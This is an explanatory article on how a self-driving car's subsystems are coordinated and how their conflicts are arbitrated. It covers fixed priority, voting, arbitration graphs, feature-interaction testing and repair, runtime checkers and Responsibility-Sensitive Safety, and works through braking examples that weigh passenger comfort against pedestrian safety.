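# How the subsystems of a self-driving car are coordinated, and how passenger and pedestrian safety are ranked

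## The subsystems of a self-driving car and what each is for

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which computers do the steering, accelerating and braking instead of a human driver. The hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task form its automated driving system (ADS). An ADS contains several subsystems, parts with their own inputs, outputs and objectives, which all run at once. A planner proposes a trajectory, which is a path and the speed at each point along it. A safety checker tests that trajectory, and an emergency brake can act regardless of the planned speed. The subsystems' outputs are usually compatible, but they sometimes conflict, and the car can't follow conflicting outputs at once because it has only one set of brakes.

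Such conflicts raise two questions that are easily confused: which subsystem prevails when two issue incompatible commands, and whose safety the prevailing subsystem's objective protects. A car might let its emergency brake override every other subsystem and still put pedestrians second, if engineers had set the brake to fire late to spare passengers false alarms.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

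The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades cars from level 0 to level 5 by how much of the driving a human must still do. *Self-Driving Cars* (Badue, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) describes a level 0 car as one that may issue warnings and intervene briefly but never has sustained control. A car whose only automation is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes hard without the driver when a collision is imminent, therefore counts as level 0. *Functional System Architectures towards Fully Automated Driving* (Taş, Kuhnt and colleagues) describes the higher levels. At level 2, the software handles several controls together while the driver monitors it. At level 3, it drives in certain modes and notifies the driver when a human must take over. Level 4 requires no driver within a defined use case, such as taxi rides in one city, and level 5 would require no driver in any use case.

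At levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance, a person can settle any conflict between subsystems by taking the wheel. A level 4 taxi has no driver to do this, so its engineers have to decide beforehand what the car does when its subsystems conflict, including when none of them has a good option.

### One moment of driving

In *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues work through an example that involves most of a self-driving car's subsystems. A car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph, with traffic coming the other way. A van standing half on the pavement just before the crossing hides two pedestrians there from the car's sensors, and one of them might step into the road.

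Companies cut the driving task in different places, so the division below is a common one and no firm's exact blueprint.

| Subsystem | What goes in | What comes out | What engineers built it to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Data from cameras, radar and laser ranging (lidar); stored maps | The car's own position; the position and speed of the objects around it | An accurate picture of the scene |
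| Prediction | That picture | Likely movements of other road users | Forecasts close to what people then do |
| Planner | Picture, forecasts, route, traffic rules | A trajectory | Lawful, comfortable progress without a collision |
| Control | The trajectory | Steering, throttle and brake commands | The smallest gap between planned and actual motion |
| Safety checker | The trajectory, sometimes with separate sensor processing | Approval, rejection or a replacement | No execution of a trajectory that breaks a set limit |
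| AEB | Distance and closing speed of an obstacle | Hard braking | Avoiding or softening an imminent collision |
| Post-crash response | Signs of an impact or a fault | A minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stable stop | No further harm |
| Remote assistance | A question from the car | An answer or a suggested course | Getting a car past a situation its software cannot resolve |

Perception does not detect the pedestrian until they clear the van, even though it is working correctly. Badue and colleagues split this stage into a localiser, which estimates the car's position against stored maps because GPS is unreliable among trees and tall buildings; a tracker for moving obstacles; and a detector for signs and lights. Bagschik and colleagues also want perception to record explicitly which areas the sensors cannot see. Prediction can then assume either that those areas are empty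 or that somebody may come out of each one, and that assumption largely determines how the car behaves.

In the architecture of Badue and colleagues, the planner is a chain of four programs. One finds a route, another generates candidate paths along it, a behaviour selector picks a target point and speed about five seconds ahead, and a motion planner computes the trajectory as a list of commands (*v*, *φ*, Δ*t*), each giving a speed, a steering angle and a duration. At 25 mph, the car travels about 56 metres in five seconds, so the planner takes the van and the crossing into account well before anyone can see the pedestrian.

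The planner should use that time to bring the car to an "adequate speed" for approaching the crossing, which is the safety goal Bagschik and colleagues set. They make this speed depend on how far the sensors can detect objects, how hard the car can brake on the road surface, and what might be hidden. A car with speed *v*, reaction delay *t* and braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (both assumed for illustration), the car needs 14.5 metres to stop from 25 mph and 6.6 metres from 15 mph. If a pedestrian appears ten metres ahead, the slower car stops with more than three metres to spare, while the faster one hits the pedestrian at about 18 mph, even with flawless braking.

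The controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. A safety checker may intervene before it does. The survey by Badue and colleagues describes a simple early version, an "obstacle avoider" between the motion planner and the controller that typically lowers the speed. The robotaxi company Zoox (2026) describes a more independent version, which uses its own perception and algorithms to judge whether the planned trajectory is safe to execute.

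AEB acts later still. NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to carmakers, lists emergency braking and evasive steering separately from the software that plans the drive. In a driverless car, the checker and the emergency brake can overlap. A Zoox job notice, *Software Engineer* (2026), describes a Collision Avoidance System that seems to combine the two, since it runs in parallel with the main driving software and both detects imminent collisions and reacts to them.

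If the car does hit her, post-crash response takes over. For this scene, Bagschik and colleagues choose a complete stop as the "risk minimal state", and they use the same stop as the fallback for electrical failures that leave the car unable to keep driving even with reduced capability. They chose it because stopping on a city street is ordinary and need not endanger the passengers. This reasoning doesn't apply in the fast lane of a motorway.

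Remote assistance has almost no part in the emergency itself. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff answer questions the car initiates, and that the car can use or reject their advice. In February 2026 it had about 70 of these agents on duty for 3,000 cars, too few to watch every car. The median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 to those abroad. At 25 mph the car covers 1.7 to 2.8 metres in that time, before anyone has looked at the screen. Remote staff are more useful before an emergency, when a car is unsure how to get round an obstruction, and afterwards. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only Waymo's Event Response Team, the American group that deals with crashes, could move a stopped car.

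Practice differs between firms. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies, records that Tesla's staff may take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. All seven companies said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is hard to reconcile with a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

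### In what sense a subsystem has a goal

A simple automatic emergency brake divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes when that time drops below a threshold that engineers chose. At ten metres and 25 mph, the time to collision is 0.9 seconds, so the system brakes if the threshold is 1.2 seconds but not yet if it is 0.8. The subsystem's "goal" consists entirely of that threshold, and it has no desire to protect anyone.

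A planner usually has an objective that it minimises or maximises. In a classical planner this is a cost function, which gives each trajectory a single score by adding weighted penalties for things like harsh braking or small clearances. Engineers can also instil the objective through training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that learns in simulation from rewards and penalties for its actions. Post-crash response instead follows a fixed procedure that starts after an event such as an impact or a fault.

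All of these depend on a decision about how much risk is acceptable. A human driver passes the parked van at a speed that suits her own tolerance for risk, without having to define that tolerance. Bagschik and colleagues point out that engineers must explicitly define and document the limit for an automated car, although there is no common definition of acceptable risk. They propose letting the car compute part of the answer as it drives, from its current view and the state of its brakes. The car can then choose its speed with better information, but this doesn't settle how much danger to a hidden pedestrian is acceptable to save the passengers a few seconds.

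### Four ways to disagree

Different objectives are the most obvious source of conflict. In Badue and colleagues' scheme, the motion planner has to keep passengers comfortable, while the obstacle avoider downstream is there to prevent collisions and slows the car if necessary. Both can be working correctly when the planner sets a speed of 25 mph and the obstacle avoider reduces it to 10.

Subsystems can also interpret the same scene differently. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so the fast part of the perception software finds room to pass, while a slower model trained on images and text flags the fire as a reason to turn round. Research cars have handled such disagreements in different ways. In the comparison by Taş and colleagues, a car from Ulm University merged all its sensor data into one probabilistic model,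 which resolved contradictions before planning began. An Audi prototype kept two descriptions of the scene separate, one based on maps and positioning and the other on what the sensors perceived, and switched to a safe state whenever they diverged. Merging causes fewer interruptions but makes it harder to notice a contradiction that might have exposed a faulty sensor. Keeping the sources separate leaves the contradiction visible but doesn't show which source is wrong.

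The subsystems also work over different time horizons. A planner that looks five seconds ahead and a brake that considers only the next second can produce different responses to the same street, and the brake's response may come too late to matter, as the stopping distances above show. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* criticizes the way companies judge their own crashes on these grounds. In the case it discusses, a child came out from behind a vehicle, and the industry model measured how the car reacted once the child was visible, but not whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. Koopman seems right to focus on that earlier caution, because it depends on the planner, and a model that starts when the child becomes visible evaluates only the braking.

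The last source is a change of mode that switches a subsystem off, or switches one on where it does not belong. The Braunschweig group found this problem while analysing an unmanned vehicle that follows road workers along the hard shoulder at up to 6.5 mph. Even with no component broken, unclear responsibilities among the workers could in some cases have let unmanned operation start where the design forbade it. Testing parts one at a time will not reveal a hazard like this, since every part does what its specification requires. Driverless taxis also change mode: several companies told Senator Markey's office that a car that cannot reach its remote staff quickly enough will typically pull over, at which point the planner's destination no longer applies.

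### Modular and end-to-end designs in service

The table above describes a modular car, in which separate programs pass each other results that an engineer can read. An end-to-end model replaces most of that chain with a single neural network trained to turn sensor data into a trajectory. When subsystems in a modular car conflict, an engineer can check the logs to see which one requested braking. An end-to-end model balances progress against caution within its learned weights, so there are no competing commands to look up. Engineers can see conflicts again if the company adds anything outside the network, such as a checker or an emergency brake.

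Most designs on the road in late 2026 are hybrids of modular and end-to-end systems. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects both pure approaches because many small modules become impossible to maintain and a pure end-to-end network is too opaque to trust. Waymo's system uses a few large models whose parts exchange learned numerical codes along with human-readable information such as objects and road layouts. A separate layer checks every trajectory the models produce. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the best models hallucinate, or produce confident falsehoods. Because he is talking about Waymo's rivals, his claim is weaker evidence than an independent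 assessment would be.

Zoox keeps a more traditional layout, with localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control as five integrated functions and the independent collision check alongside them. Tesla has moved furthest from this layout, with an end-to-end network that uses only cameras. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a conventional safety-certified one. Its software debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a driver-assistance system marketed as "Level 2++", which is not a level on the SAE scale.

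Waymo's driverless service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In November it suspended commercial freeway trips in all its markets. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА, attributes the decision to a Californian ban that followed incidents in a construction zone and around highway patrol vehicles. Tesla serves only Texas and Florida, but its registered fleet in Texas grew from 42 vehicles in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

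### Whose safety the objectives cover

These design choices don't determine who benefits. Badue and colleagues write that the decision-making software takes account of "passengers' safety and comfort"; they mention pedestrians as an example of moving obstacles, which the car must avoid hitting. Avoiding obstacles protects pedestrians too, but comfort benefits only passengers, and any weight engineers give it in the planner can make the car less safe for people outside.

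Zoox states more fully whose safety it measures. Before releasing new software, it estimates how many miles its cars would drive per collision, per injury and per death, counting harm to its own passengers, to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and to people in other vehicles. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautions that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification. A total over everyone can also improve while the figure for one group gets worse, so a car could pass such a test by making its passengers much safer and pedestrians slightly less safe.

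## How competing commands are reduced to one

Arbitration turns several competing commands into the one the car carries out. A separate program between the subsystems and the controls can do this, or a planner can do it internally by weighing every consideration before it outputs a command. Most arbitration methods were developed for mobile robots in the 1980s and 1990s. They differ mainly in whether they discard the losing commands or let them influence the result.

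### A braking conflict worked through

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (27 mph) with a pedestrian standing 15 metres ahead. Its cruise control, which holds a set speed or follows the car in front, outputs an acceleration of +1 m/s². Its automatic emergency braking (AEB) outputs −8 m/s². If AEB has priority, then ignoring reaction delay, the car stops in 12²/(2 × 8) = 9 metres, 6 metres short of the pedestrian.

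Averaging the two commands gives −3.5 m/s². From 12 m/s, the car would need 20.6 metres to stop, but the pedestrian is only 15 metres away. Its squared speed on reaching them would be 12² − 2 × 3.5 × 15 = 39, so it would hit them at about 6.2 m/s (14 mph).

Weighting the average towards AEB helps only up to a point. With a weight *w* on AEB and 1 − *w* on cruise control, the car's acceleration is 1 − 9*w*. Stopping within 15 metres takes a deceleration of 4.8 m/s², so *w* must be about 0.64 or more. If the pedestrian is 10 metres away, *w* must be at least about 0.91, and at 9 metres it must be 1, which gives AEB full priority. Extra subsystems also weaken the braking. If a comfort function that outputs an acceleration of 0 joins the plain average, the impact speed rises from 6.2 to 8.6 m/s.

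Averaging works worse for steering. If one subsystem outputs "steer left" to get round an obstacle and another outputs "steer right", either command would avoid it, but their average sends the car straight into it. The safe commands fall into two separate ranges, and an average can easily fall in the dangerous range between them.

### Fixed priority

Fixed priority avoids this problem because it never mixes commands. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, developed an influential version of the idea in 1986, building his robots' control software in layers. The bottom layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it to explore. All the layers ran at once, and the lower ones kept working if a higher one failed. A higher layer took control by replacing a signal in a lower one with its own for a set time.

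In Brooks's robots, the layer for more complex behavior overrode the obstacle-avoiding reflex, so that layer had to account for obstacles too. A car has the opposite order if its reflex, automatic emergency braking, overrides its cruise control. Engineers who have chosen a priority scheme must therefore still make the more important decision of which subsystem overrides which.

In a car, the arbitration program runs many times a second. Each cycle, it goes down a ranked list, gives the controls to the first subsystem whose condition holds, and discards the other commands. This takes almost no computing time, and an engineer can check afterwards which subsystem was chosen. But the program also discards the information behind the rejected commands. If the planner had chosen gentle braking because a lorry was close behind, AEB's full braking does not take the lorry into account. AEB's false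 alarms also get the same priority as its correct ones. And if AEB's condition stops holding halfway through a stop, cruise control can start accelerating towards the pedestrian the car was braking for.

### Voting, arbitration graphs and single planners

Voting keeps more of that information. In the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN), which Julio Rosenblatt developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a subsystem doesn't output one preferred steering command. It scores every command on a shared list from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The arbiter multiplies each score by the subsystem's weight, adds up the results and picks the command with the highest total. Here is an invented example with an obstacle straight ahead:

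| Candidate | Obstacle avoidance (weight 2) | Route following (weight 1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +1 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| Straight | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Right | +1 | +0.1 | 2.1 |

The car goes left. It doesn't split the difference between left and right, because the scores show that the middle option is bad.

Other functions can still outvote obstacle avoidance. If a lane-keeping function and a comfort function are added, each with weight 1, and both score straight ahead at +1 and either turn at −1, the totals become 0.2 for left, 1 for straight and 0.1 for right. The car then drives into the obstacle. A weight above 2.4 on obstacle avoidance would prevent that, but could be too low once another function is added. A more robust fix is to let a safety function rule out candidates, which is close to what an independent safety checker does.

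For speed, DAMN instead had each speed function submit a maximum speed, and the arbiter chose the lowest, so a majority of functions could not override the lowest limit. A turn that is safe at 15 mph may not be safe at 40, so many of the speed functions took the chosen turn as an input.

An arbitration graph, a method that grew out of robot football, organises behaviours in a tree. Each behaviour has a command, an invocation condition that determines whether it may start, and a commitment condition that determines whether it may continue. An arbiter picks among the behaviours whose conditions hold, and can itself be an option for an arbiter higher up. A car might have a priority arbiter at the top that ranks "emergency stop" above "drive normally". "Drive normally" could be a second arbiter that scores the expected results of staying in lane, moving left and moving right, and picks the best.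 Having separate conditions for starting and continuing can keep the car from releasing the brake too early. For example, the emergency stop might start when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, but end only once the car is stationary or the road has been clear for a second. Engineers have to write these conditions by hand, and a behaviour whose invocation condition wrongly fails won't start, however high it is in the tree.

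The remaining option is to replace rival commands with a single planner, which generates many trajectories and scores each on all criteria at once, usually with a cost function. In the braking example, it could find that −6 m/s² stops the car in 12 metres, 3 metres short of the pedestrian and more gently than AEB would. A priority scheme could never have chosen that command because neither subsystem proposed it. Clearance and comfort still conflict, and the weights engineers give them determine whether 3 metres counts as enough. A single planner also relies on one picture of the road, so one perception error can spoil every option. Companies that keep an independent check or an emergency brake outside the planner, as Waymo and Zoox do, still need a rule for when the two conflict.

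### Correct functions that fail together

Software engineers call a self-contained unit of functionality, such as AEB or cruise control, a feature. A feature interaction occurs when one feature changes the behaviour of another. This is an old problem in telephone networks, where call waiting and call forwarding could both apply to the same incoming call. Some interactions are intentional. They are dangerous when each feature meets its own specification but the combination breaks a safety requirement.

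*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) reports a search for such failures in two versions of a partial self-driving system from IEE, a company in Luxembourg. Both versions had four features: adaptive cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and automatic emergency braking (AEB). Pedestrian protection braked for people, and AEB braked for other obstacles. An integration component received their commands and selected which ones reached the brake, throttle and steering. The two versions differed in the rules IEE's engineers had written for that component.

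Some conflicts are easy to resolve. If cruise control outputs acceleration while a pedestrian steps into the road, pedestrian protection should take priority. Other conflicts depend on the situation. If a light is about to turn red and the car ahead accelerates through it, sign recognition should take priority only if the self-driving car can stop safely, which depends on its speed, the weather, the road and the distance to the car behind. In this system, both braking features also issue acceleration commands once the danger has passed, to return the car to its earlier speed, so their commands are not always the cautious ones.

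The researchers connected the software to a physics-based simulator containing the car, one car ahead of it, one pedestrian and one traffic sign. Each test specified starting positions and speeds, the pedestrian's direction, the sign's position and one of ten levels of fog. At every branch of the integration code, their search program, FITEST, tried to break each of five requirements: avoid hitting pedestrians, avoid hitting other cars, stop at stop signs, obey the speed limit, and keep a safe following distance.

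FITEST gave each test a distance from 0 to 3 for every pairing of a branch with a requirement. A distance above 2 meant that the test hadn't reached the branch. Between 1 and 2, the test had reached the branch, but the integration component hadn't replaced the responsible feature's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking. Between 0 and 1, the component had replaced the command, but the test still met the requirement. A distance of 0 meant that the test violated the requirement. FITEST then combined and altered the tests closest to zero and ran the new ones. A test counted as an interaction failure only if it violated the requirement in the full system but not when the responsible feature ran alone.

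In 20 runs of 12 hours on each version, FITEST found an average of 5.9 failures in one version and 7.2 in the other. A search for branch coverage alone found 0.4 and 1.8, and one that combined coverage with requirement violations found 2.1 and 2.8. All three searches executed every branch of the integration code, which many software projects treat as a mark of thorough testing, yet the other two missed most of the failures that FITEST could find.

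Ben Abdessalem and colleagues showed IEE's engineers four of the failures, picked at random. The engineers agreed that interactions had caused them, said they hadn't known about the failures, and identified ways to change the rules. This is good evidence that the method finds real faults, though the engineers reviewed only four cases. The figures can't be used to estimate how often such failures would happen on a road, because FITEST deliberately looked for the worst combinations.

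### Repairing the priority rules

Two years later much the same team tried to repair the rules automatically. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, worked on two industrial systems with the same four features and 204 integration rules each. The software checks the rules in order at every time step, and the first match decides which feature controls the car. A simplified excerpt runs as follows:

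1. If the time to collision and the distance to a detected pedestrian are both below their thresholds, activate pedestrian protection.
2. If the time to collision is below its threshold and the object is not a pedestrian, activate AEB.
3. If the car is slower than the leading car, activate cruise control.
4. If the car is above the speed limit and near the sign, activate sign recognition.
5. If there is a stop sign, activate sign recognition.

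A car following a fast leader towards a 50 km/h sign never reaches rule 4, because rule 3 matches first, so it speeds past the sign. The team's program, ARIEL, swapped the two rules and lengthened the distance in the speed-limit rule so that the car would start slowing earlier.

The excerpt has another problem that affects pedestrians. Suppose the car from the braking example is travelling at 12 m/s with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, and the thresholds are 1.5 seconds and 8 metres. The time to collision is 1.25 seconds, which is below the threshold, but the distance is too great for rule 1, and rule 2 excludes pedestrians. If the leading car is pulling away, rule 3 activates cruise control. The car accelerates at 1 m/s² until the pedestrian is 8 metres away, then brakes at 8 m/s² and hits them at about 5.5 m/s. A cardboard box in the same place would have triggered AEB immediately. These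 thresholds are invented and the full rule set may well prevent this, but the example shows that a car can brake earlier for a box than for a person even when its rules put pedestrian protection first.

To find a repair, ARIEL scored each part of the rules by how often it was active when a test failed and how serious the failure was, so hitting a pedestrian at high speed counted for more than hitting one slowly. It then changed thresholds and operators or moved rules, reran the tests, and kept versions that made progress on at least one failure. Running a full test suite took 20 or 30 minutes, so ARIEL tried one candidate repair at a time. The two systems' suites had four and two failing tests. ARIEL fixed them all in each of its 20 runs per system, taking an average of five hours for one system and eleven for the other. A random search that could make several changes at once fixed them all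 in 12 of 20 runs on the first system and 5 of 20 on the second.

The company's engineers had mostly suggested adding new rules. They came to prefer ARIEL's repairs because every extra rule makes the list harder to maintain and may introduce new faults. But ARIEL can't add rules, so it can't fix a failure caused by a missing one. Its measure of success also depends entirely on the tests, and the suites contained only nine and seven. In the repaired excerpt, the stop-sign rule is still below cruise control, so under those five rules alone, a car following a faster leader would drive through a stop sign. Other rules among the 204 may prevent that. Rerunning a search like FITEST after each repair would still be sensible, because a new order can create conflicts that no existing test covers.

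### Resolving a conflict as it happens

Some researchers have tried letting the car choose between competing commands as it drives, instead of following a fixed list. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) describe two such approaches in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* before proposing their own.

One method picks the safest value for each actuator. In the braking example, it compares +1 and −8 m/s² and chooses −8. This works well when one direction is clearly safer, as harder braking usually is, but steering has no such direction. Choosing separately for each control can also produce a combination that no subsystem intended. For example, if the planner is steering around a cyclist into the oncoming lane at a steady speed and automatic emergency braking (AEB) adds full braking, the car may stop in the path of oncoming traffic.

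The other approach is to state a requirement and pick the feature most likely to meet it. If the requirement is to stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, the software predicts the result of each command and chooses AEB, which leaves 6 metres. This handles steering better because the software predicts where the car will end up. However, it needs a reliable forecast, and the choice depends on which requirement the engineers wrote. If the requirement were to avoid being hit from behind, the software could choose the opposite command.

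Chu and colleagues object that both approaches, like fixed priority, discard one feature entirely. Their alternative relaxes the requirements of both features until a single course of action can meet them. Engineers set each feature's original requirement and the minimum to which it can be relaxed. When two features conflict, the software predicts several steps ahead and solves an optimisation problem to find the actions that relax the requirements least. If no solution exists, it falls back on one of the original commands.

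To compare solutions, the method uses *robustness*, a measure of how well the system meets a requirement. For a rule such as "stay above 5 metres for two seconds", robustness is the smallest margin over the period. A drone at heights of 6, 3 and 5.5 metres has a robustness of 3 − 5 = −2, a violation. The software can relax the 5-metre threshold or shorten the period. If it shortens the period to the first moment, the robustness becomes +1, and the degree of weakening is 1 − (−2) = 3. This may be tolerable for a drone's height, but shortening the period over which a car must keep clear of a pedestrian could leave out the moment of impact, so engineers would have to set the minimal requirement very carefully.

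The team tested the method on two simulated drones. The first carried a donated organ. Its delivery planner could conflict with a feature that landed the drone when the battery fell below 40 per cent, a threshold the software could relax to 20 per cent. The second had to stay more than 10 metres from a pursuing drone, which the software could relax to 2 metres, while keeping away from the edge of its map. The team ran each drone through 25 random scenarios, twice with weakening and twice with fixed priority, changing the preferred or fallback feature between runs.

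Weakening the requirements gave higher average robustness across the two features in both cases, but it did not give the firmer guarantee of minimum robustness that the researchers had also predicted. In its worst run near the map edge, the drone violated the boundary requirement with a robustness of −22.26, compared with −46.26 when the other feature had priority. Sometimes the drone was already in a position where it could not avoid a violation, and no acceptable relaxation existed.

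Computing time is another obstacle for cars. Each resolution took 0.28 seconds on average, which was fast enough for a drone controller that updated twice a second. At 12 m/s, a car travels 3.4 metres in that time. It could still stop if the pedestrian were 15 metres away. If the pedestrian were 12 metres away, the car would stop with 3 metres to spare if it braked immediately, but would hit them at 2.4 m/s if it braked after the delay. Faster computers would reduce the delay, but more complex requirements could lengthen it.

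Chu and colleagues suggest that a priority method may suit emergency braking better, because even a small loss of performance there is unacceptable. This seems right, because if engineers forbid any weakening of the pedestrian requirement, cruise control has to give way completely, and the method gives the same result as fixed priority but takes more computation. Weakening requirements looks more useful for ordinary conflicts, such as how much speed to give up for a wider gap.

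### A design that ranks the law first

*DriveMCP* (Nadiri, Cina and Rad, 2026) presents a driver-assistance prototype with a different order of priority. A model that processes images and text reads the road signs. One service then looks up the local traffic code, another estimates grip from the weather, and a third reads the vehicle's fault signals. When the software combines their outputs, it gives legal compliance the highest priority. It then refines the recommendation for safety and traction, and can lower the recommended speed further if the brakes have a fault.

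The ranking causes no difficulty for speed limits. If the legal limit is 80 km/h and the weather service calls for 60 on a wet road, driving at 60 complies with both. Because a limit is a maximum, "law first" means picking the lowest speed, the same rule that DAMN used. The order would matter only if the legal action were the more dangerous one. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the car can't stop in time, and the free space is across a solid centre line. If the law never allows crossing the line and the software always puts the law first, the car stays in its lane and hits the pedestrian. Traffic law may allow an exception for emergencies, but the software then has to retrieve and apply it correctly within a fraction of a second.

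When the legal requirement and the safe target differ, Nadiri and colleagues' prototype shows the driver both and explains why. This is reasonable for driver assistance, but it would not work in a driverless taxi.

Their experiments don't show whether the law should come first, because no version ranked safety above it. The team used three kinds of simulated route: rain with foreign-language signs, a border crossing, and variable speed limits. On these they compared the full system with versions that lacked legal retrieval, the expert services or the final safety arbiter, which decides whether to warn the driver or intervene. The full system committed 0.2 to 0.3 infractions per 10 kilometres, against 0.9 to 1.1 for the image-and-text model alone. Without the arbiter the rate was 0.3 to 0.4, so most of the improvement didn't depend on it. Measuring infractions also favours a system that ranks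 legality first.

The system responded to hazards slightly worse with the arbiter than without it. Its average response took 0.69 to 0.73 seconds with the arbiter and 0.67 to 0.70 seconds without it. With the arbiter, it also first reacted about 0.2 seconds closer to the potential collision. The paper claims better hazard response than all three comparison systems, but its results don't support this. The arbiter did better in a separate test with degraded brakes, where near-collisions fell from 0.4 to 0.2 per 10 kilometres.

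More seriously, the published formulas contradict the reported results. The arbiter computes a risk score *r*, which can't exceed 1, and intervenes only if the car is too close to an obstacle and the value of acting exceeds the value of warning by more than 0.2. With the paper's constants, the value of acting is *r* − 0.6 and the value of warning is 0.6*r* − 0.05. The difference, 0.4*r* − 0.55, is never higher than −0.15, so the arbiter should never intervene. Yet the paper reports 1.8 interventions per 10 kilometres at this setting, so the team must have run different constants or formulas from those published.

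In the braking example, with healthy brakes and a dry road, the obstacle at 15 metres is inside the formula's minimum gap and *r* is 0.6. Acting is then worth 0 and warning 0.31, so the prototype would warn the driver about the pedestrian and leave the braking to the driver or another system. Nadiri and colleagues say that certified braking systems should remain in place beneath the prototype, and with these values the pedestrian's safety would depend on those systems.

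## Safety checkers that can overrule the planner

Nadiri and colleagues keep certified brakes beneath a model whose advice might be wrong. Driverless cars often have a similar arrangement, in which a capable planner that engineers can't fully verify does the driving and a simpler, verifiable program can overrule it.

Road testing alone can't verify the planner. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours. At an average of 30 mph, a driverless car would have to drive 30 million miles to provide evidence that it matches this rate, and 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer. Changing a single line of the planning code would mean starting again. The paper was written at Mobileye, which supplies driving chips and software and sells an alternative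 to counting miles, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. A small checker can be mathematically proved never to approve a trajectory that breaks its stated limits.

### Propose, test, accept or replace

Engineers originally proposed the Simplex architecture to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the system, but a monitor can switch control between it and a simple, safe controller. Self-driving car engineers often call this the doer/checker pattern, with the planner as the doer.

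Many times a second, the car's planner proposes a trajectory and the checker tests it against fixed limits, such as a minimum distance to every obstacle near the path. If the trajectory passes, the controller carries it out. If it fails, the car follows a fallback trajectory, already computed by the software, that ends in a safe state, usually a stop.

The car needs a fallback ready before it tests a trajectory. If it started looking for one only after rejecting the trajectory, it would keep moving while it searched and might no longer have a safe way out.

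Engineers disagree about how to ensure that the fallback itself is safe. Some verify the backup controller in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft ground-avoidance system that always performs the same roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Others leave the backup unverified, compute during operation where it would take the vehicle, and keep the latest trajectory found to be safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that such checks can replace advance verification, even when both controllers are neural networks that sometimes output unsafe commands. Cars need this second approach more, since no single manoeuvre suits every street.

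### The minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker needs a definition of "too close". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues provide one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas meant to capture a careful driver's duties to other people. Its simplest rule is not to hit anyone from behind, so the minimum following distance is the gap that lets a car stop in time even if it responds late and the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

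Suppose the car is travelling at speed *v* and needs a response time *ρ* before it starts braking. In that time it covers *vρ*. It might also have been accelerating, at up to *a*, which adds ½*aρ*² and raises its speed to *v* + *aρ*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, so it needs a further (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* to stop. Meanwhile, the vehicle ahead, travelling at speed *u* and braking at no more than *B*, moves forward by at least *u*²/2*B* before it stops, which the formula subtracts:

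*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

For a stationary obstacle, *u* is zero and the last term disappears. For example, a car travelling at 12 m/s might have a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during the response, and braking of at least 6 m/s². During the response, it covers 6 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres through accelerating. It then needs 13²/12 = 14.1 metres to stop from 13 m/s, so the minimum distance is about 20.3 metres.

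The pedestrian in the earlier braking example was only 15 metres from a car at this speed, so RSS would already have classed the situation as dangerous. With the same parameters, RSS would allow a 15-metre gap only if the car was travelling at 9.9 m/s (22 mph) or less. RSS also gives pedestrians their own margin because they may move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate a margin of 50 centimetres for someone standing in a residential road, assuming the person takes half a second to respond and can speed up or slow down at 2 m/s².

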